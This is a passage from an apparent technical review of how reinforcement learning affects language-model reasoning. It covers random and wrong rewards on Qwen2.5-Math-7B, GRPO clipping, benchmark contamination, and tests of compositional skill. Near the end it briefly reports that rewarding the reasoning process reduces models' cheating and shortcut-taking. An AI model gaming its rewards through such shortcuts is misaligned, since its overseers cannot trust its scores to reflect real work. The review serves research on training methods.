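The benefit was smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and the random, wrong-label and format rewards each added about 10. AIME 2025 was released after all the models' training data ended. On that test, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest of those gains equals little more than one problem.

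Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the reward was random, wrong or for format alone. The OLMo models gained substantially only from correct rewards.

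### Reasoning in code

The team found that the models wrote their solutions differently even before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers and, with no means of running the code, predicted the output itself. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and the random reward eventually raised it to 95.6%.

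If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points and roughly half of what the random reward produced. The estimate is crude, because the problems the model first answered in words may be unusually hard or unusually well suited to code. Shao and colleagues tested the effect directly by making the model, before reinforcement learning, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points, to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

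The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code in 92.2% of its answers but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without it. Nearly all of its gain from training came from problems on which it stopped using code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards reduced this model's use of code, while random rewards had no significant effect. This fits the idea that random rewards strengthen whatever the model usually does, which helps only if its usual method is also its more accurate one.

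Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave rewards only to answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward produced the same MATH-500 gain as before. They think training may also have reduced other faults, such as repetition. *Mirage or Method?* reports that spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code, then less as its answers in words became more accurate.

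### How a coin toss can change a model

Under GRPO, random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong and whether it uses code or words. If six of eight rollouts are correct, a fair coin rewards three of the correct ones on average and gives the other three a 0. The answers with a 0 get a negative advantage, which cancels the positive advantage of the rewarded ones on average. Random rewards therefore don't work because most of the rewarded answers are correct.

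Even if the updates average to zero, each one can still change the model, because every group of rollouts pushes it in some random direction. A single run can therefore end with a better or worse score than it started with, but for a model that starts near 50%, the gains and losses should roughly cancel over many runs.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping adds a consistent push. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was sampled. With the usual limit of 20%, the effect on a token depends on how far it has moved:

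1. While its probability is within 20% of the old value, rewards and penalties both count, and their average effect is zero.
2. Once its probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect but penalties still do, so the average push is downwards.
3. Once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, further penalties have no effect but rewards still do, so the average push is upwards.

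Slides for the team's talk, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), apply this to a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never occurs. The upward push begins when the probability falls below 0.68. The downward push is also impossible for any other token that starts above about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.02 can leave its range in both directions, by rising above 0.024 or falling below 0.016. Clipping therefore tends to protect the model's likely choices, and so its usual way of working.

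### Tests of the clipping explanation

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping from the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They switched it off in one run. In others they made only one update per batch, so no probability had moved by the time of the update and clipping had no effect. With clipping, random rewards added about 21 points and increased the use of code. Without it, they produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although some runs improved considerably by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

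Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also traced the effect to the training algorithm. They trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true average gradient, left its score unchanged, while PPO and GRPO, which both clip, changed it considerably. They then tested GRPO without a language model, on a simple problem with two options that had the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

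But with the language model, GRPO raised the score in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in its random seed. If clipping pushes the model towards its usual methods, ordinary drift was evidently enough to overcome that push. A gain from a single run with random rewards is therefore poor evidence about the average effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the push from clipping under random rewards is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They derive a maximum for clipping's total effect on an answer, which depends on the size of each update, the length of the answer and how often its tokens reach the upper clipping limit. That calculation concerns the upper limit, but the push on the likely token in the slides comes from the lower one.

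Chen and colleagues do find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, which could produce a gain about as large as Qwen's in any test that samples answers at an ordinary temperature. In Karan and Du's experiments, a low sampling temperature, which also favours likely tokens, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by about 19 points without further training. However, Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy did not improve performance by itself, since a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

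Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. A coin toss does harm when it rewards a wrong answer or penalises a right one, and a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers to reward. They report gains for Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some of these models were distilled, so the results do not necessarily contradict the failures that Shao and colleagues saw in ordinary Llama models. The explanation is incomplete because it covers why strong models lose less from random rewards, but not why their scores improve.

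### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems and their solutions, a fault known as contamination. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer, even though the model had not seen the whole question. The results in per cent were:

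| Model and benchmark | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Qwen model had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining. It could also complete 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of those from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench is a newer set.

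To test whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which the model could not have seen before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, even beyond their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding every wrong answer and no right one quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination rather than mathematical strength, because a strong model should have benefited on the new problems too.

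However, besides being unseen, the new problems test a different skill from MATH-500. They are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, while MATH-500 mostly requires the model to choose a method. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with this kind of arithmetic, even in a model that had memorised no test problems.

Contamination does not easily explain the results on Minerva. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for only one of the benchmark's 272 problems (0.37%), close to Llama's rate of zero. Yet in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report that spurious rewards changed scores most on Minerva and MATH-500. A model might remember an answer without the exact wording of the question, but better formatting seems at least as likely an explanation, since a format-only reward raised the smaller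 Qwen-Math model's Minerva score by 14 points in the one-example experiments. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would have made any memorised answer wrong.

Yan and colleagues looked inside the trained model for signs that it had memorised answers. During training with wrong-label rewards, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the Qwen model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. The team interprets this difference as a sign that training had created a direct route from a familiar question to a stored answer.

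They then copied the trained model's internal activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying recovered much of the gain up to layer 20, but the recovery dropped sharply at layer 21. They infer from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers raised or lowered scores on contaminated benchmarks.

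These experiments are better evidence of where the change happens than of whether it comes from memory. The team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that test. The comparison with Llama has a similar weakness, because spurious rewards had not improved Llama and so left little extra accuracy for the copied activations to recover.

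Spurious rewards still slightly improved the Qwen model's score on LiveMathBench, which it had not memorised. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so even they do not attribute all of the improvement from spurious rewards to memorisation.

### Starting scores that were too low

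Part of the gain may appear only because the model was given a poor prompt before reinforcement learning. A chat template wraps each question in conversation markers and instructions, which a model straight after pretraining has not practised with. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template considerably lowered the scores of its base models. Without the template, and always choosing the most likely next token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well before reinforcement learning as it did after reinforcement learning with the template. They conclude that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template.

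Shao and colleagues report a related result in the post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They replaced the usual prompt with lorem ipsum placeholder text, followed by the question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training.

Adding that to the starting score of 49.4% gives 68.8%, compared with 70.8% after training on random rewards and 78.5% after training on correct ones. With 500 test problems, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference. A better prompt would therefore account for nearly all of the gain from random rewards but leave about 10 points of the gain from correct rewards unexplained. The trained models might also score higher with a different prompt, so 10 points is only a rough estimate of what correct rewards added.

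If a prompt alone raises the starting score, the ability was available without any change to the network. This is better evidence of elicitation than a gain from training alone. However, the higher score does not distinguish between the other explanations, because a prompt, like training, can help a model recall an answer, use code or stop repeating itself.

### Random rewards as a probe

Qwen has not published its training data, so nobody can check directly what Qwen2.5-Math-7B had learned before these experiments. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The model first trained on a broad collection of mostly web text, then went through mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected, more task-focused material. The team trained copies from both phases for 500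 steps each, using reinforcement learning on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems, and compared correct rewards with random ones.

An early copy, after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, gained about half a point from each reward. A copy from the end of the first phase, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

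The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised their answers. Yan and colleagues had also found no sign of memorised benchmarks in OLMo-2-7B. Random rewards can therefore produce a gain without contamination, although the mid-training data may well have included similar problems. Lower entropy alone doesn't explain the gain, because the starting scores came from always choosing the most likely token, and making that token even more likely would not change the answer.

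But the third stage is much less stable than its name suggests. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have ended at a mean of about 8% to 17%, close to where they began. Across the twelve mid-training copies the team tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

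Random drift could produce this pattern even if training didn't consistently push the model in one direction. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain more than 80. If a small random change to the network is sometimes enough to make it use a skill it already has, a few lucky runs will raise the average even when most runs don't improve. The copy from the end of the first phase started with an even lower score but gained very little, so the starting model must still matter.

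Mao and colleagues tested that by training two copies on exactly the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One came from the end of the first phase and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They did this first with rollouts from the earlier copy and then with rollouts from the later one, running each combination 16 times:

| Source of the rollouts | Copy trained | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
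|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many wrong answers can be rewarded by a coin toss. That number was the same for both copies within each pair of rows, but the later copy gained more in every pair. Both copies also gained more on average from the later copy's rollouts, so the quality of the answers seems to matter too.

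The model's score could rise sharply even when random tokens replaced the training questions. The team tested this on a copy saved 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% at the start. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run scored above 23% at any point. Because the prompts contained no real problem, the model can hardly have learned arithmetic from its rollouts. The instruction may have led it to practise setting out and finishing a solution, which would help on real problems if it could already do the calculations.

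Mao and colleagues use these results to define reachability, the highest average performance a model can attain from its current state with a given set of training methods and budget. If the methods include training on correct answers, a high score might only show that the training taught the task, so they restrict the measure to methods that use no information about which answers are correct. The average gain from random rewards is then a lower limit on what the model can reach.

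They prove that random rewards meet this condition by imagining the same run with a different verifier, but the same coin tosses and random choices of tokens. Every rollout and update would be identical, because nothing in the run uses the verifier. The proof does not cover picking the best run afterwards, because that choice uses the correct answers. By the measure used for one-example training, choosing the best of 32 runs adds at most 5 bits. That is very little information, but it matters when only a few runs improve. The averages are therefore a better guide than the highest scores, which the paper often emphasises.

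Reachability is close to the substantive meaning of "latent" because it measures what a model can do within a stated budget. But it differs from pass@k, because testing it involves changing the network instead of sampling more answers. Mao and colleagues have not yet compared the two, and they acknowledge that the models may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably. A pass@k test of the untrained copies would show whether they already solved the same problems occasionally.

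### What the gains imply for elicitation

A coin toss cannot identify good answers, so any repeatable gain from rewarding answers at random must come from what the model already knows, the wording of the prompts or the training algorithm. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can raise a benchmark score considerably without teaching the model any mathematics. They provide much less evidence about how it makes rare behaviours more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used code in 65% of its answers, so this was its usual method, and a mechanism that protects likely tokens would work against a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers.

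Similar scores on MATH-500 do not show that correct and random rewards work in the same way. In the OLMo model at the end of its first phase, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones added 4.3. The sharpening view can explain this gap if the model occasionally solved such problems before training, since correct rewards would select those solutions and random rewards would not. But the random-reward result is not itself evidence for that explanation.

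The size of the original gain is specific to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its default prompt and a benchmark that was largely in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, considers the cause still unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new training method on several model families and comparing it with spurious rewards. A method that adds 15 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 has done worse than random rewards did.

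## Tasks the base model cannot solve by sampling alone

Random rewards can only bring out what a model already has. The strongest evidence that correct rewards can do more comes from tasks that the trained model solves but the base model fails, even with as many samples as is practical. In several experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned separately, and they solved problems that the base model had failed to solve in about a thousand attempts. This usually worked only when the model could already solve some simpler combination occasionally. The results count against the strictest form of the sharpening view, but they don't show that training can build abilities from nothing.

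### Long training runs and the problem of format

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on ProRL, an unusually long training run, is a well-known challenge to the sharpening view. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they argue that prolonged training makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Yang's comparison provides little support for this claim in mathematics, where the ProRL model became able to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve three times as many. The comparison did not cover other kinds of task, and long training may still have added abilities there.

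A base model that scores zero on an unfamiliar task may still have the skill. If the verifier accepts answers only in a certain form, a model that never uses that form scores zero at every k, however well it understands the task. A very low score can be mostly due to how the answers are presented, as with the biology questions in the one-example experiments. To show that the base model lacks a skill, an experiment has to show that the model gives acceptable answers to easier versions of the same task. This is much easier with artificial tasks, where the researchers control both the difficulty and what the model has learned beforehand.

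### Combining invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both in turn to "aabc" gives "cba". The model has to predict the output without writing code. A problem's level is the number of functions nested inside one another.

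The training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The team then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct answers, so that it learned what each name stood for. This fine-tuned copy is the base model in the comparisons below.
2. The team trained further copies without showing the definitions again. They used one set of functions for this training and kept another set for the tests. Some copies learned from a 0/1 reward, on single functions or on pairs. Another learned pairs by rejection fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which the model answers the problems and then trains on its own correct answers.

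The accuracy on new combinations, in per cent, was:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on problems that included two nested functions also raised accuracy on problems with four from about 1% to 15%, although none of the training problems had more than two.

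The other copies failed too often for mistakes in single functions to be the explanation. The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of those right. If it had applied them one after another with the same accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems. More than half of the unsuccessful copies' wrong answers ignored the nesting altogether. The copy trained on pairs with reinforcement learning never ignored it, and its most common mistake was in carrying out a single function.

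With more attempts, the base model caught up on problems with one or two functions. On problems with five, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024, the opposite of the crossing pass@k curves that Yue and colleagues found. Answer format can't explain the widening lead, because the base model answered the easier problems in the same format. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found mainly sharpening because they used tasks that the base model could already solve with enough samples, which left little for training to add.

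A problem that the base model fails 1,024 times can therefore become solvable through 0/1 rewards, as long as the rewards come from easier problems that the base model can sometimes solve. Here, the base model solved many of the pairs when given enough attempts, so training had correct answers to reinforce. Selecting those answers doesn't alone explain why the model could then solve longer chains for which it had never earned a reward.

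It is less certain that chaining functions was new to Llama, because its pretraining data almost certainly included nested function calls in code. The first stage of training consisted of more than 100,000 answers that each used only one function, so it may even have suppressed a habit the model once had. Ruling this out would require knowing how well the original Llama traces nested functions when it can see their definitions.

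A further test supports the idea that the model learned a general habit rather than one specific to strings. The team fine-tuned a model on both the string functions and the simplest problems in the number game Countdown. It solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run included Countdown problems. A model that had learned to combine strings but had no practice in Countdown failed completely. Sharpening could still explain the gain on three-number problems, since a model that succeeds 17% of the time can already do the task. The gain on four-number problems, from almost nothing to about 6%, is smaller but harder to explain that way.

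Other studies also found that practising skills separately is often not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of generalisation in mathematics, models trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of isolated skills reached good accuracy on those skills, often above 69%, but almost always failed problems that required both at once. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on the combined tasks.

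### A grammar with known pretraining data

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small network from scratch on text from an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. The pretraining text consisted of chains of these rewrites, one rule at a time, so the researchers knew it contained no demonstrations of shortcuts.

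In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long word to the single letter it came from, writing at most 256 tokens. Difficulty 1 problems could be solved within this limit by writing out one rule at a time. Each further level added one step beyond what would fit, so the model had to find a shorter route. The reward was 1 if the answer was well formed and ended in the right letter, whether or not the rewrites in between were valid.

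With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at Difficulty 1, 3 of 16 at Difficulty 2 and 1 of 16 at Difficulty 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at Difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO training on the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at Difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

It did so by merging steps. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can contract "bae" directly to "a", which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. Training first made the model better at single steps. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and had overtaken single steps by about 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model wrote were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts to reuse.

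A copy trained by rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It tried plenty of shortcuts too, but many of them broke the rules of the grammar. The difference comes from what each method does with failed answers. For any feature of an answer, such as a particular rewrite, the direction of GRPO's update depends on:

share of correct answers with the feature − share of wrong answers with the feature

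Suppose two of the four rollouts for a prompt are correct, and an invalid rewrite appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones. GRPO makes the rewrite less likely because it is more common in the wrong rollouts (100%) than in the correct ones (50%). Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong rollouts and trains the model to copy the correct ones, including the invalid rewrite. This may also help explain why imitation did so poorly in the string experiment.

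The model found the shortcuts by departing only slightly from what it already tended to produce. During training, it sampled only from its five most likely tokens at each position, so every token in a new macro was already in the model's top five when the macro first appeared. Training had changed the network gradually up to that point, and each update could shift the probabilities a little. This is consistent with the earlier finding that trained models mostly choose tokens their base models already rank highly, even though the base model could not in practice have produced the resulting answer.

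The pretraining data also determined whether shortcuts developed. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros. Adding more contractions without putting them in sequence didn't help. The base model therefore needed some practice in sustained reduction, even though it had never seen a macro.

The difficulty came from the length limit, so the experiment tests a rather specific ability. The model learned to write valid shortcuts, but this does not mean it reached answers that were previously impossible by any route. With more room, the base model might have solved some of the harder problems one rule at a time.

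### The same test on a language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using circuits made of logic gates such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens and fine-tuned the model to simplify circuits by removing one gate at a time. With up to 1,024 attempts, this fine-tuned base model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted within 128 tokens, so it could do the individual steps and write them in an acceptable form.

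The harder circuits came in four sets of 40, which required the model to save between one and four lines. The base model rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the four sets within 16 attempts. An automatic check confirmed that every step in these solutions was logically valid, and each solution used at least one macro.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not simply memorised strings. One macro it learned removes "Y exclusive-or Y", which is always false, from a longer expression. Training required this macro in one kind of expression, and the model also applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits with another kind that neither stage of training had required or demonstrated. But it did not use absorption, a standard rule that simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of the 11 circuits where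 the rule applied.

That failure shows that the generalisation was narrow. It also makes it less likely that training merely brought out Boolean algebra Qwen had learned in pretraining, since textbooks cover absorption too. The gains on the two hardest sets were small, at 10 circuits out of 80, but the base model had 64 times as many attempts.

### Better steps and whole solutions

A solution can also go from practically impossible to common without the model learning any new way to combine steps, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. In a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35%. The effect of the same improvement depends heavily on the length of the task:

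| Steps | Success at 50% per step | Success at 90% per step | Attempts for an even chance at 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 35% | 710 |
| 20 | About one in a million | 12% | About 727,000 |

A base model that gets each step right 50% of the time would probably solve the ten-step task at least once in 1,024 attempts, but would almost certainly never solve the twenty-step task. By the sampling test, training therefore only brought out a latent behaviour in the first case but created an ability in the second, even though the change in the model is the same. The base model's difficulty also comes partly from having to write a whole answer without help. If someone could check each step and ask for a new one whenever it was wrong, the model would finish ten steps after an average of only 20 tries.

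Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four made-up systems of algebra. In one, the elements are settings of a three-rotor machine, which combine by adding letters position by position. If A is 0, combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Most of the models were already instruction-tuned before this training.

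Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its success rate on those averaged about 60%. The product of the accuracies on single steps predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. No training rollout contained a chain, so no reward could have selected one, and practice on single steps was enough for the model to solve whole chains.

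It is less clear that the base model could not solve any of these problems before training, since it probably could solve some of them, but too rarely to succeed in 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a five-step task in which the success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70%, raising the success rate on the whole task from 0.24% to 17%. Even at 0.24%, a model has a 27% chance of solving the task at least once in 128 attempts.

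Format may also have played a part, because the verifier accepted only exact answers in a box. When training began, the models earned almost no reward even on single-operation problems. If they were failing to box their answers, or hadn't yet learned the unfamiliar notation, they would have failed every chain of operations for the same reason, and fixing that one fault would look like gaining many new abilities at once.

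These results seem to conflict with the string experiment, where practice on single functions did not help with longer chains. The models probably failed for different reasons. Working through a list of similar operations, such as adding up a column of numbers, is a familiar procedure, so improving the accuracy of each step was enough. In the string experiment, the models were already fairly accurate on single functions but ignored the nesting, and more practice on single functions did not correct this.

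Wang and colleagues call the longer solutions a new capability, while accepting that training may not add new knowledge. Someone who holds the sharpening view could accept all their measurements and say that training sharpened the individual steps. The ability is certainly new to a person who needs a twenty-step task done, because no practical amount of sampling would have produced a solution. But looking at the steps is more useful for predicting what training will achieve, because researchers can measure step accuracy in advance, and it largely determines whether the whole task succeeds.

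Multiplying the chances assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. If a model gets all the steps right on some problems and all of them wrong on others, its success rate on long tasks can be far higher than the figure in the table, which would make the apparent jump after training smaller.

### When training can combine skills

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a failure that it describes as in tension with the string experiment. The model had to solve chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the earlier fine-tuning had covered only the individual problems, even though the model had all the component skills. When the fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five.

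The choice of training problems probably explains much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for solving pairs, which the base model sometimes solved. *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five, where a model with no practice in chaining may never have earned a reward.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu turns this into a way of predicting the result of training. It uses two measurements of the base model on a given task. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within the largest feasible number of samples. The other is how reliably it carries out each component skill when told which operation to perform and given the right starting point. Since one weak skill can spoil a solution, the lowest of these scores counts. The predictions are:

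| Complete solutions | Component skills | What to expect from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Found by sampling | Present | More reliable solutions, with most of the gain at low k |
| Rare or absent | Present | New combinations if some rewards are reachable, otherwise little without examples or partial credit |
| Rare or absent | Missing | Little, until other training supplies the skills |

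If a model produces complete solutions but fails tests of the component skills, Qu distrusts the measurements, because the model may be using a different method or recalling the answer.

The experiment used three small models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Each problem combined two to four operations. Fine-tuning first taught the models both operations almost perfectly, with either no examples of combinations, 100 or 300. The same GRPO procedure followed in every case. The scores in per cent on 150 new problems, averaged over three training runs, were:

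| Model | Combination examples | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 300 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 97.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
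| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |

The two Qwen models could do both operations but never combined them, and without examples, reinforcement learning changed nothing. With 100 examples, they solved a few problems before reinforcement learning and many more afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B's score at 64 attempts rose by 30 points, so training did more than make its existing solutions reliable. Where the model could already solve most problems, training mainly improved its score at one attempt, which is consistent with the sharpening view.

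Gemma learned even though it had solved none of the test problems before training. But Qu found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, or roughly one success in 20,000 samples if each of the six was solved only once. These rare rewards were apparently enough for learning to start. A claim that a base model "cannot" solve a task should therefore be based on the training problems as well as the test set.

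The results support the measure of complete solutions much more clearly than the measure of component skills. Qu also fine-tuned models on only one of the operations and then on 300 examples of combinations. These models almost always failed the other operation when tested on it alone, yet used it in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%, whereas the test of component skills would have predicted failure. Qu accepts that measuring these skills has not yet been shown to improve the predictions.

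Knowing the component skills did help indirectly, by reducing the number of examples of combinations a model needed before it could earn rewards. After 100 such examples, the models that knew both operations could solve some complete problems, while those that had learned only one solved none and gained nothing from reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial reasoning tasks and controlling every stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach. For the same amount of computation, including mid-training gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to a new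 context only if the model had at least a little exposure to that context in pretraining.

The same study reports that rewarding the reasoning process reduces cheating and makes the reasoning more faithful. *Reproduction logbook*, an entry in the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge, disputes part of this. In the study's released results on difficult problems, rewarding the process reduced the share of shortcuts from 46% to 38% or less, but pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% or less. The logbook is a weak source because it relies on existing data and models and does not repeat the training, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that rewarding the process always extends what a model can do.

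Bansal and colleagues (2026), cited by Qu, applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining and found gains at large k as well as at one attempt. When they first fine-tuned the models on example answers, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the models could already do. Some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the fine-tuning before it.

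In all these artificial tasks, the researchers knew the component skills. A natural mathematics problem can have several valid solutions with different steps, which makes it much harder to tell whether a model lacks a skill or only the ability to combine the skills it has. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. A larger model may already have encountered many more combinations in pretraining, which would let it earn rewards on more tasks but also make it harder for researchers to find a combination that is new to it.

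## Why training survives many wrong rewards

In these artificial tasks, a program could check each final answer exactly. Most verifiers are less reliable. They can reward wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers* cites measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

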